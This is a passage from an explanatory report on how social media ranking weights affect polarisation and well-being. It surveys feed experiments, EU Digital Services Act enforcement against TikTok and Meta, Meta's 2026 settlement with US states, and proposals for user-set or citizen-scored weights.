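Piccardi and colleagues ran a similar test, but altered feeds according to the content of posts instead of changing a weight. They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or animosity towards the other party's supporters, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. In one experiment, the researchers moved these posts far down the feeds of half the participants. In a parallel experiment, they added extra hostile posts to the feeds of half the participants.

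Participants rated the other party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, ratings were 2.1 degrees warmer in the group with fewer hostile posts than in its control group, and 2.5 degrees colder in the group with more. Both estimates are uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. But luck alone would rarely move feelings in the predicted direction in two separate experiments. Since 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

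Anger while browsing fell by about 5 points out of 100 when users saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. The researchers no longer detected any change in emotions in the survey at the end. They compare the change in warmth to about three years of the national trend in partisan dislike, but they measured it the day after the experiment and don't know how long it lasts.

Demoting hostile posts cut exposure to hostility by 91%, while adding them raised it by only 23%, yet feelings changed by about the same amount. This is the most interesting result for someone deciding how strong a demotion should be, but the experiment can't quite establish it. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts do most of the damage, in which case a mild demotion would achieve little. Or perhaps the true effects differ a good deal and the margins of error are too wide to show it.

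The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested gentler changes for much longer. After months of altered feeds, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other had narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The change on the team's broader index of partisan dislike was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. It was barely statistically significant, and the study had ten main outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely, though the result is somewhat more credible because four of the five rankings targeted this outcome. Trust in other people also rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

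Two of the rankings individually reduced partisan dislike by a measurable amount. One moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage. The other inserted articles from 95 news organisations with varied politics. A version of the first ranking that promoted constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no detectable effect. Demotion may therefore matter, but Stray and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the two versions.

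People's experience of the sites became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the news ranking and from one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives two possible reasons: the team never tested the rankings on users beforehand, and news about opponents may be "kind of a downer". The ranking that demoted toxic posts reduced dislike by about as much as the news ranking without detectably worsening people's experience, so it looks like the better one for a company to try first.

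On Bluesky, Brady's team found that their engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. People with the engagement feed thought their networks were more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. A third feed, which held back very frequent posters and toxic posts and favoured constructive ones, reduced exposure to outrage. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

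That last result may differ from the worse experience in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge because the studies used different baselines. The challenge tested its rankings against those that Facebook, X and Reddit had refined for years, while Brady tested an alternative against an engagement feed that academics had built for the study. Bluesky's users also lean left, and people who chose a small network may want different things from a feed.

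### Switching the whole ranking off

In the largest of these experiments, Guess and his co-authors moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in autumn 2020. People used the apps less and saw a substantially different mix of political content. After three months, the researchers could detect no change in partisan dislike or political attitudes, though many people had expected a large one. Companion experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation.

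In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study had ignored a series of temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its ranking after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The changes presumably included the increased weight on publishers' quality scores that Zuckerberg approved that November. For part of the experiment, the ranked feed therefore did more than usual to limit misinformation.

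This matters most for the finding by Guess and his co-authors that the ranked feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) accepts that the temporary measures may have caused the difference. It also cites a separate analysis of browsing data from the same election, which found that Facebook amplified low-quality publishers overall and that changes to the ranking reduced visits to them.

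Science's editors, who had published the study, responded to the objection by writing that the emergency measures might have affected its conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta had been citing the paper to defend itself.

Guess and his co-authors published a reply alongside the criticism. Their experiment is still sound evidence about the feed Facebook ran in late 2020, because random assignment made the comparison fair for that period. The critics' letter is also mainly about the finding on untrustworthy sources, while the study is best known for its finding on attitudes. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but added that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. The critics are right that the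 feed in the study wasn't the one Facebook normally ran, and that readers needed to know this.

Gauthier and colleagues found another possible reason for the missing effect on attitudes, one that doesn't depend on emergency measures. About a quarter of their participants had been using X's chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could switch algorithmic ranking on for some people and off for others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

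| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, possibly chance |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02, possibly chance |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Among people who started on a chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to a ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one produced no comparable difference. The sample was large enough to detect one, because three times as many people had started on the ranked feed.

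The probable explanation is that ranking changed whom people follow. X's ranking showed more conservative posts than time order did, many more posts by political activists, and less than half as many by news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't. Turning ranking off doesn't undo these follows, so a person who followed an activist they found through the For You feed still sees that activist's posts in time order.

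If Facebook's ranking had shaped people's networks in a similar way before 2020, three months of chronological order would have changed little even in a normal year. Nobody has tested this on Facebook. On X, the people who had chosen chronological order were older, more educated and more interested in news than other users. The researchers adjusted for these differences and the pattern remained, but people who seek out that setting may also react differently to losing it. The shift in views came mainly from Republicans and independents. X has since replaced the ranking system, so these figures describe the old system's effects in 2023.

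### Where the results agree and clash

The experiments on X and Bluesky and the audit by Milli and colleagues all found that engagement ranking shows people more political or hostile material than chronological order does. They also found that it changes what people see far more than how they feel or what they believe.

In these experiments, partisan dislike changed when researchers targeted hostile posts, but not when they switched the whole ranking on or off. These results are compatible. Switching to time order removes some angry posts by strangers, but on X it also more than doubles the share of posts from news organisations, and the two effects may cancel out. Targeting hostile posts changes one part of the feed and leaves the rest roughly the same.

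Milli and colleagues found that single tweets made readers feel worse about their political opponents, while Gauthier and colleagues found no such change over seven weeks. A reaction measured seconds after reading may fade. The longer studies are better evidence of whether a feed polarises people, though the tweet-by-tweet ratings are better evidence of which posts annoy them.

### What this offers someone choosing a weight

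None of these experiments changed a weight in a platform's own formula. Piccardi's experiment, which demoted hostile political posts, came closest. Its results support adding a penalty for such posts but don't establish how large the penalty should be.

Gauthier's result implies that if a ranking leads people to follow new accounts, restoring the old weight won't restore the old feed. Launch reviews could easily miss this. A team testing a weight should therefore record whom people start to follow as well as what they click on, and pay particular attention to new users, whose networks are still forming.

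These studies provide much less evidence about how such a change would affect engagement. Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect, but their study was too small to distinguish the differences it found from chance. Participants shown fewer hostile posts had 1.49 sessions a day against 1.53 in the control group, a fall of 2.6%, and reposted 0.46% of posts instead of 0.74%. The guardrail in the invented harassment test was a 0.4% fall in sessions. If the spread of people's session counts is about as large as their average, detecting a fall that small requires roughly 16 / 0.004², or a million, people in each group. Correcting for each person's earlier habits would reduce the number, but not to a few hundred. A product manager who wants to refuse the demotion can truthfully say that nobody has shown its effect on engagement to be acceptably small.

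The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has better data on use, with mixed results. Its rankings cut active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and raised it by 19 on X. The researchers don't know why the sites differ. Piccardi's participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X, so for people like them, 19 more seconds would be a gain of 0.7%, which is more than Kuaishou got from training its ranking on satisfaction surveys. On X, at least, the existing ranking apparently left room to reduce hostility and increase use together. On Facebook, the lost time could well make the new rankings fail a launch review.

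These experiments show almost nothing about how creators would respond because, like a company's small A/B tests, they reach too few people for creators to notice. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would have a reason to write more constructively and calmer users would share calmer posts. They could be right, since the complaints Facebook received after 2018 suggest that publishers and political parties do respond to weights. But creators could also learn to make posts that a classifier scores as compassionate and readers find insincere, which would shrink the benefit.

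*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for every user. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rose in about a third of the simulated cases. That share hardly depended on how many people got the new feed, which suggests that the result depended on the month. A single experiment lasting a few weeks could therefore fall in an unusual period and get even the direction of the effect wrong. The simulation estimates what people would retweet, but not what creators would write under the new rules. To find that out, a platform would have to change the weights for a whole country or language and let researchers compare posts by its politicians, publishers and ordinary users before and after the change with posts from places where the weights stayed the same.

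## Giving regulators, users and the public a say

A government could order a platform to change its weights for a whole country, which would let researchers watch how creators respond, but governments rarely do this. They usually require companies to explain a ranking, assess its risks or offer an alternative to it, and leave the weights to the company. Most of the controls that companies give users don't let them change the weights either.

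| Arrangement | What it reaches | Who checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to explain rankings | A description of the main criteria | Regulators and an auditor | Everyone |
| EU duty to offer a feed without profiling | An alternative to the ranking | Regulators and an auditor | Users who choose it |
| EU duty to assess and reduce risks | Possibly the signals and weights | The European Commission and an auditor | The public, in edited reports |
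| Meta's settlement with US states | An alternative feed for teenagers, and some repeated content | An auditor and the states | The states; the public gets summaries |
| China's rules on recommendations | What the ranking must promote | Government agencies | Mostly the government |
| Topic controls | The predictions for one user | The company | That user |
| Value sliders | The weights for one user | Researchers, so far | That user |
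| Public scoring of news | A signal, but not its weight | Whoever runs the survey | Whoever the publisher tells |

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Several of these duties concern ranking.

Under Article 27, a platform must state in its terms of service which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why some matter more than others. This is close to a duty to publish weights, but the platform doesn't have to give numbers. It can write that comments count for more than likes because they take more effort. Unlike the weights X published in August 2026, that sentence doesn't let anyone work out which of two posts would rank higher.

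Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. The duty doesn't change the main ranking, so its effect depends on how easily people can find the alternative and stay on it. In a complaint to the Irish regulator, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil liberties group, accused Meta of breaking this article and the DSA's ban on manipulative design. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom had brought the case, and Meta appealed the ruling.

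Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study risks to society. That data could include records of what a system recommended, which would leave researchers with less to guess than when they use test accounts. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The article also covers access to public data, and in October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over such access.

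Every year the company must also pay an independent auditor to judge whether it has met its legal duties, and then publish the auditor's report with confidential material removed. The auditor could approve a platform's risk assessment without judging whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like.

Articles 34 and 35 contain the duties with the most potential to change weights. Article 34 requires the company itself to make the first assessment of the serious risks its service creates, including how the design of its recommender system affects them. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, and these measures can include changes to the ranking.

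### How TikTok rated its own feed

TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how little such an assessment can reveal. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the sections on "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for runs of similar videos that break no rules but may harm someone who sees too many of them. TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what a person sees, and that this may affect well-being.

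TikTok then gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely. It rates the overall risk as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. A reader can't tell how much of either rating comes from the recommender system.

The main measure against these runs of videos is "dispersion", which spaces out similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates. It supports the lower rating by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that TikTok has no reason to remove, so the number of removals doesn't show whether someone still gets five videos in a row about the same thing.

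TikTok could easily collect better evidence. For example, it could report how often users see five or more videos on one sensitive theme among 20 consecutive recommendations, with dispersion switched on and off. It has had a comparison group for this. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which showed that TikTok had withheld protections against repeated harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't establish that the protections would have saved him, but it shows why a regulator that demands proof of effectiveness should also limit how many people go without a protection and for how long, and decide whether any of them can be children.

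### The Commission's 2026 findings

The Commission challenged the design of recommender systems three times in 2026. All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can still contest them.

| Date | Company | Main concern | Change to the ranking that the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Design changes, with personalised recommendations among the features at issue |
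| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | A "less engagement-oriented" recommender system |
| 6 November | TikTok | Runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image | More reliance on stated preferences; no use of viewing time |

In February the European Commission grouped TikTok's recommender system with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use its apps at night, and that teenagers could easily dismiss the company's time-management tools (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). But an engineer told to make a recommender "less engagement-oriented" would still need to know which signals should count for less, and by how much.

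The November finding is more specific. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's objection that the "not interested" button may not work for users because TikTok selects videos "based on viewing time, over their choice to see less of certain content." The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

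A feed that ranks videos by a weighted sum could keep favouring a type of video after a user taps "not interested" on it. Suppose the score is 0.01 for each expected second of viewing, plus the probability of a like, minus 5 times the probability of a "not interested" tap. These weights are invented, because TikTok hasn't published its own. A dieting video with an expected viewing time of 40 seconds, a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a "not interested" tap scores 0.37. A friend's clip with an expected viewing time of 10 seconds, a 15% chance of a like and no chance of a "not interested" tap scores 0.25. If the user then taps "not interested" on a similar dieting video and the model triples its estimate of another such tap to 3%, the dieting video's score falls to 0.27, which still ranks it above the friend's clip.

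| Situation | Dieting video | Friend's clip |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tap | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| After the tap | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| After the tap, with viewing time ignored | −0.13 | 0.15 |

Tapping "not interested" lowers the dieting video's score by more than a quarter, but the video still comes first. Ignoring viewing time puts the friend's clip well ahead. Changing the "not interested" weight from −5 to −6 also puts the clip ahead, but only just, because the dieting video would then score 0.24. A regulator could therefore require that the button work and let the company decide how. Banning a signal is simpler to state, but banning viewing time disadvantages people who hardly ever tap anything, because it may be the best evidence the system has of what they like.

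The ban would also need a precise definition. TikTok could remove viewing time from the final sum and still use people's viewing histories to predict what they will like. Someone who lingered on dieting videos might then get more of them because TikTok would predict a higher chance of a like.

A complete ban on using viewing time would be unusually easy to check from outside. Testers could run two groups of automated accounts that tap the same buttons on the same videos and differ only in how long they watch. If the two groups' feeds differed by more than chance would explain, TikTok would still be using viewing time somewhere.

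The Commission says it reviewed roughly 20,000 videos with help from mental health specialists and system-design experts, and also used TikTok's internal records. It keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. As a result, independent researchers can't yet check how it reached its conclusions, although TikTok can examine the case file. One official told Martin that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." That is plausible for showing that the feed repeats itself, which anyone can observe from its output, but testing without that access would be a less convincing basis for choosing a new weight.

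In February a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users already had direct and intuitive control. The replies quoted in the coverage include no figures on how well that control works, which is the point in dispute.

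A better objection to the Commission's approach comes from a critic who wants action against compulsive design. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), about the Meta case, argues that a company could not have worked out from Articles 34 and 35 that it had to switch off autoplay. The DSA doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll. The Commission could have issued guidelines after a public consultation, as it did on protecting minors, but it chose to announce specific demands in individual cases. The article describes these demands as an opening offer in a negotiation that would take place mostly out of public view.

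If the companies fight, the cases will be slow. In the Commission's case against X, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on addictive design in July 2027 and one on runs of similar videos in April 2028, with Meta's in between. Each decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and appeals would add years. If X keeps changing its weights as it did in autumn 2026, it will have changed them many times by then.

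The Commission has proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" makes the rule weak, because a company could comply by adding a predicted survey answer to its weighted sum with a tiny weight, which would barely change the order of the feed. A stricter version could require a company to show that removing the survey signal would change a meaningful share of what children see.

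### Meta's settlement with the American states

American states have made more progress with Meta, but mostly on matters other than ranking. On 26 August 2026 a federal judge in Oakland entered a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce, ending four states' trial against the company. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion. Most of the product changes concern when and for how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook.

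According to PPC Land (2026), the terms give Meta until late December to let teenagers choose a non-personalised default home feed, which would show posts by friends and followed accounts in chronological order. Meta must offer the choice within 10 days of identifying a new teenage account, and again every 90 days unless the teenager turns off the reminders. It can't preselect or favour either answer. A parent who supervises the account can choose the chronological feed, and the teenager then needs the parent's approval to switch back.

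These are good rules for presenting a choice, and they address some of Europeans' complaints about Article 38. But the clause concerns the home feed, so it may not affect recommendations elsewhere in the apps, such as the Reels tab. It also leaves the weights unchanged for every teenager who says no.

The term closest to ranking concerns "Sensitive Aggregate Content", posts that are acceptable one at a time but potentially harmful in quantity, such as those about nutrition, personal weight loss, muscular bodies and living with emotional distress. Meta must keep measures that interrupt repeated exposure to such posts on Instagram, where it says they already exist, and have them in place on Facebook by late February 2027. These measures resemble TikTok's dispersion. According to PPC Land, the clause sets no numerical limit on repetition, and none of the terms restricts the weights or sets a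 goal for the ranking as a whole.

EPIC, a privacy group, similarly concludes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the settlement leaves the engagement-driven system substantially intact because the chronological feed is optional. EPIC would limit every feed by default to data about the preferences a person has expressed, and let only adults opt in to more. In *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026), Josh Golin of the children's safety group Fairplay says he was disappointed that the settlement doesn't switch recommendation algorithms off by default.

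The two-hour daily limit probably does little to change Meta's reasons for ranking by time spent for most people. Meta can't gain more viewing that day from a teenager who reaches the limit, but Instagram's internal milestones put average daily use at 46 minutes in 2026. Teenagers may well use it more than that, but anyone below two hours can still be persuaded to stay longer. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit, which gives Meta a reason to recommend long ones.

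California's attorney general presents the deal very differently. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says it addresses the concerns "at the core of our lawsuit". That is fair on compulsive use, because blocking the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. will reduce night-time use whatever the weights are. A court can also enforce a time limit much more easily than a ranking goal. A New Mexico court made a similar choice that month when it limited minors to 90 hours a month.

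In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta calls the terms a new industry standard and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them, arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another." Bosworth made the same argument about beauty filters, and the settlement should eventually provide some evidence on it. If Meta is right, teenagers' time on TikTok and YouTube should rise in the participating states compared with states outside the deal, such as Florida.

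### What the auditor can see

The states and Meta were to choose an independent auditor together by late October 2026. The auditor has access to staff, data and documents, but Meta can withhold legally privileged material if it describes what it withholds. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, quotes a further requirement that the information be relevant to judging how Meta has carried out the agreed terms.

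That wording affects what an auditor can ask about ranking. An auditor could probably ask how Instagram detects and interrupts a run of weight-loss posts. It would be harder to justify asking why a comment has a certain weight, since no known term depends on the answer. The auditor also gets figures on how often teenagers see inappropriate content or have harmful experiences. If those figures rose just after Meta changed its ranking, the auditor would have a good reason to ask about the change.

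The auditor's recommendations are mostly non-binding and its full reports are apparently confidential, but it must approve Meta's plan for correcting any material weakness. It must also publish a summary of each report, including the recommendations and whether Meta followed them. Parents should therefore learn if Meta refuses a recommendation, though they may not see the data behind it. PPC Land estimates that the first summary will be due in late 2027 at the earliest.

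Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, was more pessimistic the day after the announcement. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), he called the deal a "Trojan horse" that steers regulation towards industry self-regulation. He also said he could see no monitoring of internal data, but he had had only an hour with the agreement, and the auditor's access addresses that concern. His complaint that the deal creates no general duty of care still holds, since Meta has to meet the listed terms but need not look for harms outside them. Béjar's objection that Meta gets to define harm is similar, because the agreement ties inappropriate content to Meta's own rules.

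### State control of speech

Anyone who can order a company to promote less of one thing may also be able to order it to promote more of another. China's rules on algorithmic recommendations, in force since March 2022, openly require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and to show approved material in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending searches. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government and submit an assessment of their own systems.

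The Chinese rules intervene in ranking more than any European or American measure described here. They don't need to specify weights, because a company required to put approved posts on the home page will choose weights that put them there. The government judges the result, and users have little chance to challenge its idea of what counts as a mainstream value.

The same rules also contain protections similar to those in Europe. Companies must let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the interest labels assigned to them, and must avoid designs that lead to addiction. A right to turn off personalisation can therefore exist alongside strict political control of everything else in the feed. The European system differs in that a company can challenge the Commission in court, and the law protects freedom of expression as one of the interests a platform must weigh.

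Still, the November finding against TikTok concerns videos that are legal and within TikTok's rules. A person with depression may find videos by others with depression comforting, and by ordering TikTok to space them out, the Commission would be treating that comfort as a risk. The Commission replies that it isn't asking TikTok to remove any video. That is true and important, but to the person who posted it, a demoted video may seem hardly different from a removed one.

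Rules about signals are harder for officials to misuse than rules about subjects. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos applies equally to a sad video, a football clip and a party's campaign advert, so an official can't use it to favour one of them, even though it will help some kinds of video and hurt others. A duty to interrupt runs of "sensitive" posts, however, requires someone to decide what is sensitive.

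EFF makes this complaint about the American settlement, which commits Meta to existing content standards for teenagers and lets states enforce them. Meta has used one of these standards, on restricted goods, to justify removing information about abortion medication. A state attorney general who opposes abortion could now press Meta to apply that standard more strictly to teenagers, and EFF argues that Meta has given up the free-speech defence it would otherwise have had. No state is known to have tried this. The risk is greatest where a standard is vague and the official enforcing it is elected.

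Some critics say parts of the settlement would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them, according to Calvert (2026) in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Courts haven't settled how far this objection applies to feeds. A California law, SB 976, goes further than the settlement by restricting personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Meta (2025) challenged those restrictions in court on free-speech grounds. In August 2026, three weeks before the settlement, a federal judge ruled in a dispute over a California law that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, PPC Land reports. If higher courts agree, states could require chronological defaults for minors without a company's consent.

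Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms, so it does not have to decide how platforms should weight the posts shown to them. Meta said in August 2026 that it had removed access from 756,000 accounts there. The ban does not help 16-year-olds, whose feeds companies can still rank as they like.

### What users can change

Users can sometimes change the predictions or leave the ranking altogether, but they can only very rarely change the weights. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which the company began introducing for Reels in December 2025, lets users change the predictions. It lists the topics that Instagram predicts a person likes and lets them ask for more or less of each. Removing dieting from the list should lower a user's predicted interest in dieting videos. Users can't make Instagram give less weight to viewing time, or more to whether they will be glad they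 watched.

Instagram and Facebook have also offered chronological feeds of followed accounts since 2022, which let people turn off the ranking. The experiments on X suggested that people who do this still see the accounts they followed while the ranking was on, so switching does not fully undo the effects the weights have already had.

Few people use optional controls such as "see less" buttons or Instagram's original break reminder, but about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier's experiment were already using X's chronological feed, which sits in a tab next to the ranked one. The participants were not a random sample of X's users, but the contrast suggests that people are far more likely to use an option on the main screen than one in a settings menu.

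Meta's repeated prompt will test this. A new teenage account could receive four offers to switch to a chronological feed in its first year, on about days 10, 100, 190 and 280. If 2% of those still on the ranked feed accepted each time and nobody switched back, about 8% would have switched by the end of the year. If the chronological feed were the default and 2% left it at each of four similar prompts, about 92% would still have it. At that rate of switching, whoever chooses the default largely determines which feed people use.

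That doesn't settle which default is right. People also stay with a chronological default because changing it takes effort, so even if many people used it, that would not show that they prefer it. A fairer test would make new users choose before seeing either feed, with the two options in random order, and ask them again after a month on each feed.

### Letting people set the weights

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues went further and gave people weights of their own. The 19 values that their language model looks for in posts, such as caring, achievement and tradition, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges them so that some conflict with others. The user sets how much each value should count, and the system adds up the results:

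**score = sum, over all values, of (the user's weight for the value × how strongly the post expresses it)**

Suppose one user gives caring a weight of 3 and achievement a weight of 1. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser expresses caring at 0.8 and achievement at 0.1, so it scores 2.5. A post announcing a promotion expresses only achievement, at 0.9, so it scores 0.9 and ranks below the fundraiser. For a user with the opposite weights, the fundraiser would score 1.1 and the promotion 2.7, so the promotion would rank first.

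The team tested the controls in two experiments with 141 and 250 American users. People could use them to make their feeds reflect the values they chose, and the results differed substantially from X's engagement-ranked feeds. This is good evidence that ordinary users can set a trade-off that companies usually set for them.

The study is weaker evidence that users would adjust the controls unprompted, because participants did so at a researcher's request. Nineteen sliders are also a lot to adjust for someone with only a few minutes to spare. A company could offer a few ready-made settings instead, but it would then choose the weights in each one, and one of them would have to be the default.

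Personal weights could also filter out opposing political views. The audit by Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what people said they wanted removed many posts from the other political side. A value slider could do something similar without mentioning politics, if the two sides tend to write about different values. Personal weights don't protect third parties either. A user who enjoys posts ridiculing a neighbour can choose a feed full of them, and the neighbour has no control over that feed.

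### Asking the public

A public body or a broadcaster may want one ranking that reflects what citizens in general value. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes having a nationally representative sample of people score news stories for civic values, then using software to extend the scores to a much larger collection based on the stories' descriptive data. The recommender can then use the scores as a measure of public value, alongside its predictions of what someone will click.

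Citizen scoring differs from YouTube's use of evaluators mainly in who supplies the judgement. It makes the labels more democratic but doesn't determine how much weight they get. Facebook's "bad for the world" model also relied on users' answers, but the company still chose the weaker demotion. A publisher could truthfully advertise a citizen-scored recommender system while giving public value a weight close to zero. The public would have more influence if it also helped choose the minimum share of high-scoring stories, or if the publisher had to report how often the scores changed what readers saw.

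Panels that deliberate before deciding could in principle handle that trade-off. In 2022 Meta organised discussions among about 6,000 people in 32 countries, but the subject was bullying in virtual reality, and Meta kept the final decision. Few if any panels appear to have set the weights of a large social media feed.

In the clearest working example, *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and her co-authors had donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff at a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, each build a model of who should receive a food donation. Each model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule gives them points for their positions. With three recipients, for instance, first place could be worth two points and second place one. The recipients with the most points come first. The researchers found that this made the system distribute food more fairly, and participants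 felt confident that their models represented their beliefs.

The charity had a few groups of people who could discuss a shared purpose. A video app has a billion users who want different things, and its ranking affects many people who don't use it. Its panel would also need test results like those in a launch review. Nearly everyone would agree in the abstract that harassment should count for more, so it is more useful to ask whether to accept 1.9 lost visits for each harassing post avoided. People outside the company could answer that only if it released confidential figures.

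Even a perfectly representative panel can produce scores that are unfair to a minority. Suppose 1,000 people score a news story from 1 to 5 for respectfulness, and the story mocks a group that makes up 5% of the panel. Members of the group give it 1 and everyone else gives it 4, for an average of 3.85. The story would rank above a harmless one that everyone scores at 3.8.

One remedy is a guardrail for each group, such as a rule that no story gets a boost if any affected group's average is below 2. This requires enough raters from small groups. If individual scores within a group typically differ by about one point, the average of 50 people is accurate to within roughly 0.3. With 100 raters per story instead of 1,000, the same group would have five members on the panel, and its average could be off by 0.9. The survey's organizers would need to recruit extra people from small groups, then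 weight their scores down to each group's true share when calculating the overall average.

Someone would still have to decide which groups get this protection. If every group could block a boost, supporters of a corrupt politician could keep accurate reporting about him out of prominent places by giving it a score of 1. A panel could limit the veto to insults and threats against people for who they are, and require raters to identify the passage they object to. A court or an independent board could hear appeals from publishers.
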